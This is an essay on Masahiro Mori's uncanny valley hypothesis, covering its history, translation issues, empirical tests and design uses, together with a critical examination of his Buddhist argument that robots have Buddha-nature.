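# Masahiro Mori: the uncanny valley and Buddhist thought about robots

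## Mori's career and the 1970 essay

Masahiro Mori (1927–2025) was a Japanese control engineer and lay Buddhist. In a short 1970 essay, he proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the likeness is almost complete and the liking turns into unease. He called this dip in liking *bukimi no tani*, the "uncanny valley". In 1974 he published a book, translated into English as *The Buddha in the Robot* (1981), in which he argued that robots have Buddha-nature.

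Mori studied electrical engineering at Nagoya University, then moved to Tokyo University's Institute of Industrial Science, where he took his doctorate in 1959. According to Jennifer Robertson's *No Place for Robots* (2020), his thesis was on "sample value control", or steering a process from measurements taken at intervals. His work on robots began with hands. In an interview, he showed Paré and Grimaud (2012) his first creation, a 1963 mechanism with three moving fingers. The Tokyo Institute of Technology made him a professor of control engineering in 1969, and he stayed until he retired in 1987. His laboratory took up two-legged walking in 1971. At Expo '75 in Okinawa he exhibited seven robots that moved as a swarm. He later told Kageki, in *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), that he thought they were the first of their kind in the world. Former students of his led the work on two famous humanoids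 (robots with a roughly human body plan): Honda's Asimo, and HRP-4C, an adult-size machine from a Japanese national research institute. He also founded a robot contest and a private think tank.

Mori was born on 12 February 1927 and died on 12 January 2025 at the age of 97, although the Institute of Science Tokyo's *Obituary* (2025) gives his age as 98.

Mori was never a priest, but Frederik Schodt (2020), in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, describes him as a long-time student of Buddhism, especially of Rinzai, a school of Zen whose teachers use riddles and paradoxes to disrupt fixed habits of mind. Two terms from Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that includes Zen, matter for his thought. Buddha-nature is the potential for awakening, which Mori and some schools find in all things, living or not. *Does AI Have Buddha-Nature?*, a paper on a robot in a Kyoto temple, mentions the claim from Mahayana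 texts that "insentient beings become buddhas". Emptiness is the teaching that nothing exists independently and everything arises from relations and conditions.

### How the essay came about

In 1970 an editor at *Energy*, a magazine of Esso's Japanese subsidiary, invited Mori to write for an issue titled "Robotics and Thought" and to join a round table with the science-fiction writer Sakyo Komatsu and the philosopher Natsuhiko Yoshida. Mori's essay filled three pages. The world's fair, Expo '70, had just opened in Osaka with dozens of robot displays. From Robertson's description, most of them seem to have looked like giant tin toys.

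Nobody had yet built a robot that could pass for a person, and few academics thought universities should work on robots at all. Mori told Kageki that people dismissed the machines as toys. A grant proposal to the Ministry of Education would have been too embarrassing to write, and students worried that a robot project would hurt their careers.

Mori said the uncanny valley "was my intuition," and the idea did not come from robots. He had disliked wax figures since childhood, especially their faces and hands, and the electronic prosthetic hands of the late 1960s gave him the same feeling.

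In *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori’s Buddhist Inspired Concept of “The Uncanny Valley”*, Borody (2013) sees a Buddhist subtext in the essay. On this reading, a realistic artificial hand provokes aversion, and Mori prefers a wooden hand that stands for the Buddha's compassion. The essay gives this little support. Its only reference to Buddhism is that the man who carved the wooden hand made Buddha statues, and Mori told Paré and Grimaud that the connection between the carving and his own research on fingers was pure coincidence. By his own account, he began to study Buddhism seriously only after he had started making robots.

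### The argument

*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the English version that Mori reviewed and authorised, begins with monotonically increasing functions, in which y = f(x) always increases as x increases. For example, a car goes faster as the driver presses the accelerator further. Mori remarks that such relations are so common that people take them for the only kind, and that many struggle through life by pushing without ever seeing the use of pulling back. A hike to a summit is an exception, because the hills and valleys along the way keep the hiker's altitude from rising steadily with the distance covered.

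Mori claims that affinity for robots rises and falls like a hiker's altitude as the robots become more humanlike. The horizontal axis of his graph is human likeness, or how closely a thing resembles a healthy human being, from 0 to 100 percent. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, which translators first rendered as "familiarity" and later as "affinity", and it extends below zero. The curve starts near the origin, climbs to a first peak, drops below the horizontal axis, then climbs to a second, higher peak at full likeness.

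In Mori's graph, people's affinity for a robot at first rises as it looks more human. An industrial robot is near the origin because it has no face or legs and only extends, contracts and rotates its arm, so people feel almost nothing for it. Mori puts a toy robot halfway up the first hill because it has a face, two arms, two legs and a torso, and children grow attached to it. Covering a bolted metal arm with skin and making it slightly plump moves it up the same slope.

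Mori's next example is the prosthetic hand. Makers in 1970 could already reproduce wrinkles, veins, fingernails and even fingerprints, though the colour was slightly too pink, as if the hand had just come out of a hot bath. At a glance, a stranger takes the hand for real and reacts to it as to any other hand. When they shake it, the grip is limp and boneless, the texture is wrong and the skin is cold. The stranger realises that the hand is artificial, and affinity drops below zero. Mori therefore plots the hand near the bottom of the valley, despite its high human likeness.

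The handshake story does not quite illustrate the graph, because the hand looked the same before and after. Only the stranger's knowledge changed, and it came through touch rather than sight. If affinity depended on visible likeness alone, the handshake would not have changed it. Robertson makes a related complaint, that Mori left out time. She argues that the eerie feeling probably lasts only a second or two, citing work by Hiroshi Ishiguro, who builds androids (robots made to be mistaken for people). His observers needed about two seconds to recognise an android as such. Her inference is shaky, because two seconds is how long recognition takes, and the unease would only start then.

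Mori's last example on the first graph is the puppet of *bunraku*, a traditional theatre in which three puppeteers in black work a figure about a metre tall. The puppet is far less realistic up close than the prosthetic hand. But its size stops mattering when the audience watches from their seats. Its eyes and hands seem to move like a person's, and the audience becomes absorbed. Mori places it beyond the valley, where affinity is high.

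Mori thought that movement raises the peaks and deepens the valley. A switched-off industrial robot is "just a greasy machine", but people begin to feel something for it once its gripper moves like a human hand, with the right velocity, acceleration and deceleration. But he thought a powered prosthetic hand would unsettle healthy people more than a still one. He described a model from Vienna in which electrodes on the skin detect the faint current that the arm muscles produce when the wearer intends to move the missing fingers, and the hand amplifies this signal to run a small motor. He thought a woman who shook such a hand in a dark place would shriek. He also imagined a craftsman who goes down to his workshop at night and sees the mannequins start to move.

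These are thought experiments. The smiling robot of Expo '70 comes closer to evidence, because only the speed of its smile was changed. The robot had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its designer held that the speed of a smile was crucial. At half speed, the same sequence of deformations looked creepy instead of happy. Mori told Paré and Grimaud about a similar trial in which he and his colleagues filmed human smiles, played the film slowly and found the intermediate faces extremely disturbing. That result is hard to reconcile with the graph, since a smiling person is already at the maximum of human likeness.

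Mori also plots death on the graph. A healthy, moving person stands on the second peak. At death the body stops moving and cools and the face turns pale, so Mori draws an arrow from that peak down to the bottom of the valley for still things, where the corpse lies. The valley for moving things is deeper and holds the zombie, and he writes that we might be glad the arrow does not lead there. He takes the fall from peak to valley as a clue to why people have the eerie feeling, and guesses that the feeling belongs to the instinct for self-preservation. In a footnote he adds that it protects people from dangers close at hand, such as corpses and members of other species, and not from windstorms or floods.

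Translations of Mori's 1970 essay, *The Uncanny Valley*, differ on how sure he was that the uncanny feeling is linked to self-preservation. In the authorised translation he has "no doubt" about the link, while in Karl MacDorman and Takashi Minato's informal 2005 version the feeling only "may be important" to self-preservation. In both he admits that he has not considered the matter deeply. When interviewers asked him in 2009 where the revulsion comes from, he laughed and said that it was his theory but that he could not explain it.

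Whatever the explanation for the valley, Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, where a moderate likeness already brings considerable affinity, because trying for the second risks landing in the valley. His example was spectacles, which look nothing like eyeballs but give the wearer a charming new pair of eyes. He thought a prosthetic hand could be stylish in the same way. The carved wooden hand had jointed fingers, no fingerprints and the natural colour of the wood, and he did not find it eerie. Four decades later he told Kageki that he still urged designers to stop at the first peak, and that he had no interest in robots that looked exactly like humans.

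Mori based the curve on a few anecdotes and imagined scenes, without measuring anyone's reactions, and its axes have no fixed intervals. He later described it as more "a piece of advice" to designers than a scientific statement. MacDorman (2019), in *La Vallée de l’Étrange de Mori Masahiro*, likewise treats it as a design guideline and says that Japanese roboticists at first did too.

The meaning of the horizontal axis is also unclear. On a second graph, Mori plotted two masks from *nō* theatre, one of an emaciated man and one of an old man, on opposite sides of the valley. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, points out that the old man's mask is highly stylised and looks no more lifelike than the other. He argues that the placement makes sense only if Mori was ranking what the masks represent, because the emaciated man is a ghost from hell and so less human than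 an old man. If he is right, "human likeness" mixes physical resemblance with what a figure represents, and experiments that vary only a face's appearance do not test quite the same curve.

### The original graphs and the "disabled person"

Most readers outside Japan know the curve from MacDorman's drawings, which differ from those in *Energy*. According to Robertson's comparison, Mori's first graph showed only the toy robot and the bunraku puppet, with an empty valley between them. MacDorman added the industrial robot, the healthy person and, in the valley, the prosthetic hand. These additions are faithful enough, since Mori places all three on the curve in his text.

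The second graph changed more. Mori drew the still things and the moving things as separate curves, one like a hillock and the other like a steep mountain, and MacDorman laid them over each other in a single picture. By Robertson's account the original curves held these items, from left to right:

| Part of the curve | Still things | Moving things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rise | stuffed animal (at the peak) | industrial robot, humanoid robot |
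| Valley, below zero | mask of an emaciated man, corpse (lowest), realistic prosthetic hand | zombie (lowest), powered prosthetic hand, physically disabled person |
| Second rise | ordinary doll, mask of an old man | bunraku puppet, ill person, healthy person |

Mori's original graph gives a physically disabled person (*shintai shōgaisha*) negative affinity, next to a zombie and below a puppet. The redrawn version leaves this item out. Robertson supposes that MacDorman dropped it out of respect. English-speaking readers have mostly seen the milder version.

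Robertson also objects that Mori writes from the standpoint of the "average, healthy person" (*ippan kenkōsha*), relies on a shrieking woman to make his point and calls the realistic prosthetic hand pathetic (*itaitashii*). She reads him as blaming the wearer of such a hand for disturbing other people's complacency, and she sees in this "an almost callous indifference" toward disabled people. She adds that most Japanese makers of prostheses, contrary to his advice, produce lifelike fingers and limbs that let wearers go about everyday life almost as if they had no disability.

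She is right about the graph. Mori plotted only the device on the curve for still things, and he could have done the same on the other curve, but there he plotted the person as well. He also considers prostheses only from an observer's point of view. He assumes that his readers sympathize with people who have lost a limb, but he never asks what a wearer wants from a hand, or whether a hand that usually goes unnoticed might be worth occasionally shocking a stranger.

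The accusation that he blames the wearer is harder to support. Mori addresses designers throughout, and he asks them for artificial hands that people would be pleased to be seen wearing, as they are with glasses. Robertson herself writes with approval of Sophie de Oliveira Barata and Yamanaka Shunji, two designers whose artificial limbs deliberately depart from natural forms, and Mori was recommending something close to that in 1970. His motive was still largely the comfort of the onlooker, and he does not consider wearers who prefer a lifelike hand. Even if Mori was right about how onlookers feel, a point on his curve would measure only their unease, not how they ought to treat the person who causes it.

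### The amendment of 2005

In August 2005 Mori wrote a short message for a Tsukuba workshop on the uncanny valley that he could not attend. In the message, he reconsiders both the bottom and the top of the curve. MacDorman prints it in full.

The first concerns the corpse. Mori writes that a dead face, which loses its colour and no longer blinks, may be uncanny, but that in his experience it sometimes looks more peaceful than a living one. He explains that living people constantly lose one thing by gaining another and that this conflict shows in their faces, whereas the dead are free of it. He asked where such a face belonged on the curve but did not answer. Borody takes this to mean that the corpse is no longer uncanny and has become something to rejoice about, but Mori is more cautious, saying only that a dead face "sometimes" looks more peaceful. Still, the remark is hard to reconcile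 with his 1970 guess, because an instinct that warns people away from corpses does not explain why some corpses comfort them.

The second thought concerns the healthy person, whom Mori had put at the highest point. He now believed that the face of a Buddhist statue was even more attractive and belonged higher and further to the right. The English text that Hsu quotes in *'Uncanny Valley' Pioneer Rethinks Creepy Objects* calls it "the artistic expression of the human ideal". Mori's examples were the statues of Maitreya, the buddha of the age to come, at the temples Kōryū-ji in Kyoto and Chūgū-ji in Nara, and the moonlight bodhisattva at Yakushi-ji, also in Nara.

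In the 2009 interview, Zaven Paré asked Mori why statues should stand at the top when they are as motionless as corpses. Mori answered that grace comes from their whole body, and agreed that they seem to hold movement within their stillness. He also pointed to the smooth space between the eyebrows and said that a person's face looks the same after a session of *zazen*, seated meditation.

The change affects the axis as well as the curve. The right-hand end had stood for complete likeness to a healthy human being, so a statue can belong further right only if the axis measures something else, such as closeness to an ideal of what a person could become. MacDorman similarly concludes that Mori put the concept the statue embodies above its physical appearance. Mori's advice to designers still holds, since the best-liked things on the new graph are statues that no visitor to the temple would mistake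 for a living person.

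## What tests of the uncanny valley have found, and its use in design

Mori's amendment changed the horizontal axis of his graph. The vertical axis, *shinwakan*, has given researchers more trouble. Mori coined the word, and it has no settled English equivalent, so researchers must decide what to ask people about before they can test the curve.

### Translating *shinwakan* and *bukimi*

The English name "uncanny valley" comes from Jasia Reichardt's book *Robots: Fact, Fiction, and Prediction* (1978). Reichardt did not speak Japanese. According to *Masahiro Mori und das unheimliche Tal* (MacDorman, 2019), she worked from a summary by the graphic designer Kohei Sugiura and translated *bukimi* as "uncanny" and *shinwakan* as "familiarity". MacDorman and Minato kept both words in their 2005 translation of Mori's essay, which they made in a hurry for their own use. The translation spread widely,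 and MacDorman regrets that its errors spread too.

The word "familiarity" does not fit Mori's graph, because the curve goes below zero. Psychologists usually treat familiarity as the opposite of novelty, so a thing with zero familiarity is completely new, and nothing can be newer than that. In the 2005 translation, Mori writes that strangeness "can be represented by negative familiarity". For the authorised translation of 2012, he proposed "affinity" instead. Negative affinity is easier to understand, since people can be repelled by things as well as drawn to them.

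MacDorman is not quite happy with "affinity" either, because it can also mean resemblance, which the horizontal axis measures. He thinks *shinwakan* combines two feelings, warmth towards a thing and the absence of eeriness, and one can occur without the other. Enemies, for example, feel no warmth for each other but do not find each other eerie. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) gives the opposite example, the train conductor in the computer-animated film *The Polar Express* (2004), whom viewers may like and still find creepy.

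MacDorman thinks "eerie" would have been a clearer word for *bukimi*, because "uncanny" suggests a debt to Sigmund Freud's 1919 essay, which Mori did not draw on. Freud thought the uncanny was something once intimately familiar, perhaps from early childhood, that returns after repression, but the stranger who shakes a prosthetic hand in Mori's example is not remembering anything. Mori's idea is closer to that of the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch, who wrote in 1906 about doubts over whether a thing is alive and used wax figures as an example. MacDorman kept "uncanny" in both of his translations for historical reasons.

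### Are near-human things eerie?

People who call the uncanny valley real may mean that some near-human things are eerie, that feelings follow Mori's curve, or that a single cause explains the curve. The evidence is much stronger for the eeriness than for the curve or the single cause.

Diel and colleagues pooled 247 measurements from 72 studies published between 2008 and 2021. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. However, small studies tended to report bigger effects than large ones, which often means that journals published the striking results and left out the others. When they dropped the 66 least precise measurements, the average fell to 0.68. The p-values clustered well below the usual threshold of 0.05, as they should if the effect is real.

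Some doubts remain about the size of the effect. Another 26 studies met the selection criteria but did not report enough data to calculate an effect, mostly where the result was not significant. Pictures of existing robots also differ in lighting, pose and expression as well as in human likeness. Only three of the studies that used such pictures standardised them, and the average effect in those three, 0.82, was too uncertain to rule out zero.

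These ratings also cannot settle Robertson's objection that the feeling may last only moments, because they do not record how long the unease lasted. MacDorman cites an experiment in which people who saw humanlike robots for 50 milliseconds found them about as eerie as people who saw them for three seconds did. So the unease does not depend on the two seconds that Ishiguro's observers needed to recognise an android, though this does not show how quickly it fades. In the data that Diel and colleagues pooled, people did not end encounters with near-human figures significantly sooner, although viewing time and some other signs of avoidance differed.

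### Does the curve have Mori's shape?

For there to be an uncanny valley, people must rate an android below both a person and a plainly mechanical robot. A large average effect does not show this, because people who simply prefer things that are more human will also rate the android below a person. Diel and colleagues found an effect of 1.34 on the human side of the valley and 0.64 on the robot side. The effect on the robot side was smallest when researchers asked about liking, warmth and other positive feelings.

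Diel and colleagues conclude that positive questions measure the effect poorly, since even a creepy android looks more lifelike than an unfamiliar machine. They recommend asking about eeriness. That may be good advice for studying eeriness, but *shinwakan* also includes liking, and a researcher who picks the questions that produce the deepest valley will overestimate how well the evidence supports Mori's graph.

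Tests also risk circular reasoning, as Lay, Brace and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley*. A researcher can pick a creepy robot, assume that it lies in the valley because it is creepy, and then count it as evidence for the valley. To avoid this, the researcher has to measure human likeness separately from eeriness and cover the whole range from artificial to human. This takes at least three levels of likeness, because two points can only make a straight line.

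Two older experiments that did this got different results. Burleigh, Schoenherr and Lacroix (2013), in *Does the uncanny valley exist?*, made several series of digital faces. Some series varied the proportions or realism of the face, and another moved it from one category to another. Emotional responses changed linearly with human likeness in every series except the one that changed category. They suggested that a conflict between categories had produced the valley in earlier reports.

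Maya Mathur and David Reichling collected likability ratings of real robots' faces for *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (2016) and found a valley. They found a similar one with a series of digitally composed faces. Mathur (2017) described the 80 real faces as an "objectively chosen sample", which matters because picking faces for creepiness would itself have produced a valley. The researchers also had people decide how much money to entrust to a robot in an investment game. They reported that the valley "may subtly alter" this behaviour, but Diel and colleagues list the effect as nonsignificant.

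*Virtual Faces Evoke Only a Weak Uncanny Valley Effect* (Kätsyri, de Gelder and Takala, 2019) reports three experiments with carefully matched painted and computer-generated faces, in which affinity mostly rose with human likeness. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) pooled 131 evaluations of real robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Liking rose as robots went from low to medium human likeness, which supports the first slope of Mori's graph, but too few studies had used highly humanlike robots to show whether liking then falls. People rated moving robots as more humanlike than still ones but did not reliably like them more. The paper also notes that earlier studies had rarely confirmed Mori's claim that movement deepens the valley.

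*Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (2025) pools comparisons of avatars, the figures that represent people or programs on a screen, at low, medium and high levels of realism. People found the medium ones the eeriest, which the paper attributes to odd eyes, overly smooth skin and stiff expressions. But attractiveness and trustworthiness rose with realism. This fits MacDorman's view that *shinwakan* is two things, since only the eeriness ratings show a valley.

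A test with only three levels of human likeness cannot show where the valley lies, and finer steps are hard to make. For *When a feature becomes a bug* (2026), researchers made five versions of each of eight faces, from fully human to clearly robotic, and had 100 people rate them. Some of the five levels did not differ reliably in the ratings, so the main experiment used only three.

Researchers still disagree about what to conclude. MacDorman wrote in 2025 that large studies had reproduced the characteristic shape. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) takes recent meta-analyses to suggest that there may be no valley as such, only negative reactions that depend on mismatched features, the person and the setting. MacDorman has also argued that people read too much into the graph, which he thinks shows only that the risk of eeriness is higher on the right-hand side. That is a reasonable defence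 of Mori's advice, but it leaves much of the curve unsupported, because a rising risk of eeriness does not require a first peak of any particular height, or a second peak at all.

### What causes the eeriness

MacDorman prefers the explanation that mismatched features cause the unease. The makers of an android try to make every feature humanlike, but some, such as movement, are harder to get right and end up less human than the rest. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, found good support for this idea and little for the rival one that people feel uneasy when they cannot tell what category a thing belongs to. In 2016 MacDorman and Chattopadhyay compared the two directly and found that a figure became eerier when its features were less consistent in realism, but not when its category was less certain.

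Mathur and Reichling had suspected that confusion between robots and humans caused the valley. With a larger team, they tested this in *Uncanny but not confusing* (2020), using 182 images of real robot and human faces to locate both the valley and the point where people start to see a human rather than a robot. They found a valley, but confusion did not appear to explain it. Burleigh and colleagues, however, had found that responses departed from a straight line only when the category changed, and the robot experiments in *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017) suggested that both atypical features and ambiguous categories cause aversion.

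The studies that Diel and colleagues pooled also give reason to doubt the mismatch explanation. Swapping features between faces had no significant effect overall, and neither did pairing a human figure with a synthetic voice. Distorting the proportions of a face had the largest effect of any method, with an effect size of 1.46. One possible reason is that people learn to judge the spacing of eyes, nose and mouth precisely in human faces, so small errors stand out once a face looks human enough.

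Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, combine the two explanations in one mathematical model. They assume that people have an idea of how human a typical robot looks and how human a typical person looks, and that people like what fits one of these ideas. If y is how human a thing looks, affinity is

A(y) = p(R|y) · ln p(y|R) + p(H|y) · ln p(y|H)

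Here p(R|y) is the probability that the thing is a robot, given how it looks, and p(y|R) is how likely a robot would be to look that way. The terms with H are the corresponding ones for humans. When the appearance is unlikely for both a robot and a human, both logarithms are low and affinity dips. In the paper's example, the typical robot is at 0 and the typical human at 10. Affinity is about −2.2 at 0, −3.8 at 6, and −1.5 at 10. A second version of the model also lowers affinity when a robot's appearance is more human than its movement, or the reverse.

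The researchers then showed people images that blended a robot with a human and asked how familiar they seemed. Blurring these images made the dip shallower, as the model predicted. The model also predicted that people who had first seen a blurred robot would be more tolerant of in-between faces, but they were not. The shallower dip does not distinguish between the two explanations, because blur also hides mismatched details.

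Other researchers think the unease arises when something violates people's expectations about whether it has a mind. In a 2012 study by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, people were unsettled by both a machine with conscious experiences and a human without them. Some participants only read about a supercomputer, which had no face, so mismatched features cannot explain their reaction. But 50 milliseconds leaves little time to consider whether a robot has experiences. MacDorman concludes that the effect starts in perception and that ideas about minds may strengthen it. A simpler explanation may be that people use the word "eerie" for more than one reaction.

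Mori guessed that the feeling protects people from dangers such as corpses, and later researchers have added disease. In one study that Diel and colleagues cite, fear and disgust predicted ratings of eeriness better than anxiety did. But Mori's examples do not make a good test. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) notes that corpses and zombies may disturb people because they suggest death, however human they look. Distorted animals also produced strong effects, so human likeness cannot fully explain the feeling. The feeling might have evolved to help people avoid disease and might work by making them notice mismatched features, so the two explanations are compatible.

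Mori was not much impressed by the brain research. When Kageki asked him in 2011 whether his idea was scientific, he said that brain waves change because people feel eerie, which "still doesn't explain why we feel eerie to begin with." His answer is a little too dismissive. MacDorman cites recordings in which a humanlike robot that moved mechanically produced a stronger N400, a brain response to things that do not fit together. This is evidence about the mechanism as well as a sign of the feeling. But it does not fully answer Mori's question, because plenty of things are surprising without being eerie. The model by Honda and colleagues does not explain the difference either, since it defines affinity as the opposite of surprise.

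### Robots and films

Mori told Kageki that his essay got no response when it came out, yet his advice to stop at the first peak became almost a rule in Japan. When MacDorman arrived at Osaka University in 1997, robotics professors generally regarded humanlike robots as off limits, and funding bodies avoided android projects. The professors worried that creepy machines would turn the public against robotics, which the government wanted to use to care for old people.

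Hiroshi Ishiguro built androids anyway. Around 2000 he worked in secret with doctoral students to mechanise a sex doll. The doll showed that the idea could work but was too fragile for research, so he turned to Kokoro, a Tokyo company that made animatronic figures. Together they built Repliee R1 (2001), a copy of his five-year-old daughter, and Repliee Q1 (2003). For Expo 2005 in Aichi they gave the second android a new head and hands modelled on a television newsreader. The funders barred the laboratory from showing it switched off or partly taken apart. MacDorman, who worked on it, recalls an old man at the Expo who asked where the android was while standing beside it.

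Ishiguro wanted to use androids in place of people in experiments on human interaction, and the uncanny valley is useful for that purpose. If an android pauses for too long before answering, people find it eerie, and the researchers learn that their theory of conversation is wrong. Nobody minds the same pause from a mechanical-looking robot, because nobody knows how such a robot should behave.

Mori preferred the mechanical-looking Asimo, whose design he found "more invigorating". When asked whether any robot had crossed the valley, he named HRP-4C but added that it might still be a bit eerie. He compared trying to cross the valley to carving a Buddha, where one last touch of the knife can ruin the statue. He doubted that humanoids would be much use for housework, since they could not compete on price with vacuum cleaners and dishwashers.

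A robot that looks mechanical can still be uncanny. MacDorman finds this true of Lazlo, a robot built at MIT around 2000, whose fairly abstract face resembles a skull with two cameras in each eye socket. Honda and colleagues similarly complain that designers are advised to aim for the first peak of Mori's curve without being told where it is.

Film critics began using the idea of the uncanny valley in 2001, when the realistic computer-animated film *Final Fantasy* failed at the box office. They later applied it to the films Robert Zemeckis made by animating characters with actors' recorded movements. Disney closed the studio behind them, ImageMovers Digital, after *Mars Needs Moms* (2011). In *A Christmas Carol* (2009), the stiff, frail Scrooge flies past the moon like an acrobat, a clear mismatch between looks and movement. But MacDorman warns that blaming the valley for every disliked character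 explains nothing, much like saying morphine causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

He tested the idea with an interactive story in which participants played a patient talking to a doctor. Some saw a real actor as the doctor, and others saw a computer-animated double. The doctor was either a hero or a villain, and the story ended either well or badly for him. Participants rated the animated doctor as eerier but enjoyed that version more. When the hero came to a bad end, empathy with him added much less to people's enjoyment in the animated version (a standardised effect of 0.25, against 0.55 with the actor), possibly because of the eeriness. So a character can be eerie without spoiling the story, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the uncanny valley made whole films fail.

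### Voices, chatbots and companions

Mori wrote about things that people see and touch, and researchers have since looked for the valley in voices. In *The Human Takes It All* (2020), listeners rated synthetic voices, and the more human a voice sounded, the less eerie they found the speaker. The study did not find the rise in eeriness that Mori predicted for things that seem almost human.

A newer study of AI-generated mindfulness exercises, *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025), reports that listeners found inappropriate voices far eerier than appropriate ones, by 1.71 standard deviations. This is useful for choosing a meditation app's voice. But comparing two kinds of voice cannot show the dip Mori described, and how well a voice suits its task is different from how human it sounds.

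In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?* (2026), people talked to virtual doctors that ran on a large language model. The humanlike doctor was moderately eerie, but its eeriness did not significantly predict how competent people thought it was or how much emotional connection they felt. The correlations were weak, at about −0.19, and judging from the reported p-values there were only about forty participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The analysis also did not test whether eeriness peaks just short of full human likeness.

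The same is true of *Will you accept a virtual human as a friend?* (2025), which is about virtual humans as companions and mental health support. It takes the uncanny valley from earlier research and uses perceived eeriness as the main variable. For a companion that someone talks to every day, it would be more useful to know whether the eeriness wears off, which a single rating cannot show.

Some recent work takes little more than the name from Mori. *Psychological mechanisms linking AI hallucinations to user trust and behavioral intentions* (2026) extends the uncanny valley to any image that is highly realistic but not fully natural, including AI-generated video. *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* (2026) uses the idea to explain how shoppers react to a label saying that AI was involved in a product. Such a label can't be placed on Mori's graph because it has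 no degree of human likeness, though it may well make people uneasy.

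## The argument that robots have Buddha-nature

Mori's next well-known work after the uncanny valley, which concerns how people react to machines, was *The Buddha in the Robot*, about what machines are and how people should live with them. The title of the Japanese original, published in 1974, means *Masahiro Mori's Introduction to Buddhism*. Writers often misdate the 1981 English translation to 1974, as the introduction to Paré and Grimaud's interview does.

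*Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism* (Kimura, 2015) quotes from the opening of the Japanese book. Mori writes that he had wondered since childhood why dogs are shaped as they are, and that the puzzle vanished once he began to design robots. He could now say for certain that a dog has Buddha-nature, the question posed in a famous Zen riddle. He also says that robots had led him to see the Buddha. In the 2003 reissue, he calls it a matter of course that robots have Buddha-nature too.

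### The argument step by step

The chapter on robots begins with a young man who asked Mori where in a person the Buddha-nature is. Mori did not know, and he could not remember ever putting one into a robot. The magazine *Tricycle* published an adapted version of the chapter as *Does a Robot Have Buddhanature?* (Mori, 2023). The argument goes like this:

1. Everything has Buddha-nature. Mori takes this from the *Shōbōgenzō* by Dōgen, a thirteenth-century Zen master, as the lecturer Yuian Iwasawa explained it. Buddha-nature is not an organ like the liver. It fills every hair on the body, and also the earth, the wind and the sea. It is "the principle or law that moves everything".
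2. People overlook it because they value only what suits them. Carrion disgusts people but feeds vultures. Tokyo depends on the water of Lake Okutama, yet after a typhoon the same water swept away houses downstream.
3. Things get their identity from each other. The land is land because the sea is sea, and vice versa.
4. Control also goes both ways. A driver makes the car turn, but the car makes the driver move his hands and feet in a particular way. A thermostat changes the temperature of a room, and the temperature of the room switches the thermostat. "To control, in effect, is to be controlled."
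5. Human will is no exception. Mori could build a robot that looks for a socket when its batteries run low. It would seem to act of its own free will, though he had given it its appetite. People stand in the same relation to the Buddha, or emptiness, which gave them their wills.
6. Machines come from the same source. If emptiness brought people into being, it also brought into being whatever people make.
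7. The controller and the controlled are therefore both manifestations of Buddha-nature. When someone uses a machine, "the buddhanature is operating the buddhanature".

Mori then draws a rule for living, which he says he learned from robots: people perfect their own Buddha-nature by respecting it in other people and things. This is easier to learn from robots because they are simpler than people. People resent someone who does something vile and doubt that he has the Buddha in him, but when a machine causes trouble, they can more easily see that the people who made or used it went wrong. Mori regards accidents and pollution as warnings that people have forgotten the Buddha-nature in their machines, and typhoons and floods as warnings that they have forgotten it in wind and water.

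Mori probably does not mean that a flood punishes anyone, since he told Paré and Grimaud that Shinto has divine punishment and Buddhism does not. A better comparison may be the error signal in a control system, which shows how far a process has drifted from where it should be. The comparison fits pollution, because the people who cause it can measure it and cut back. It fits typhoons less well, and it does not fit a pedestrian hit by someone else's car at all, because the pedestrian has not failed to respect anything.

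### Does the argument work?

The first step, that everything has Buddha-nature, already entails that robots have it. The other steps only help readers who find this hard to accept about something people built to serve them. Mori says the Buddha taught that all things have Buddha-nature, but Buddhists have long disagreed about whether this includes things that cannot feel. *Does AI Have Buddha-Nature?* notes that some Mahayana texts support Mori's view.

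Buddha-nature usually means the potential for awakening, but Iwasawa uses the term for the law that moves everything. A robot has Buddha-nature in this sense because it obeys that law. This does not imply that it could awaken or that it has experiences.

The word "control" also changes meaning during the argument. The car restricts how the driver can move, but it does not decide to go to work. Mori has shown that driver and car depend on each other causally, but not that both are agents. Even in the thermostat example, where neither the thermostat nor the room has a mind, someone outside the loop has to choose the temperature at which the heating comes on, which Mori calls a "predetermined point".

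Mori's example of a robot that looks for a socket brings back an outsider, the designer, who gives the robot its appetite and gets nothing comparable in return. Mori is now arguing that control comes from a common source, rather than that it goes both ways. This would be a reason to see people and machines as related, but not as each other's controllers.

Describing emptiness as a source that gives people wills is odd, because the teaching leaves no room for an independent creator, but Mori probably did not mean one. He told Paré and Grimaud that the Buddha is the truth of the universe, so "the Buddha's will" may be his name for the laws that everything follows. Step 5 would then mean that human wills have causes, which many non-Buddhist philosophers would accept. But the actions of a hungry person and a robot with a flat battery could both have causes even if only the person feels hunger.

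Pope and Metzler objected in 2008 that Mori both denies and assumes that there are free agents. In the chapter, Mori tells his readers that they are not really operating machines, then tells them to treat machines with more respect. If Buddha-nature is operating Buddha-nature, it is hard to see who could have treated machines with too little respect.

The best Buddhist reply uses the distinction between conventional and ultimate truth. Drivers and cars exist conventionally, and some drivers are careless, but ultimately neither the driver nor the car exists independently. Mori hints at something like this when he writes that all things are "neither real nor unreal". Advice also does not require a chooser outside cause and effect, because being told to respect machines can itself cause a person to act differently.

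This answers the charge of contradiction but weakens Mori's conclusion. Advice belongs to conventional truth, in which the driver still steers the car. People and machines are equal only in the ultimate sense, in which people and gravel are equal too, so the argument gives no reason to treat a robot better than gravel.

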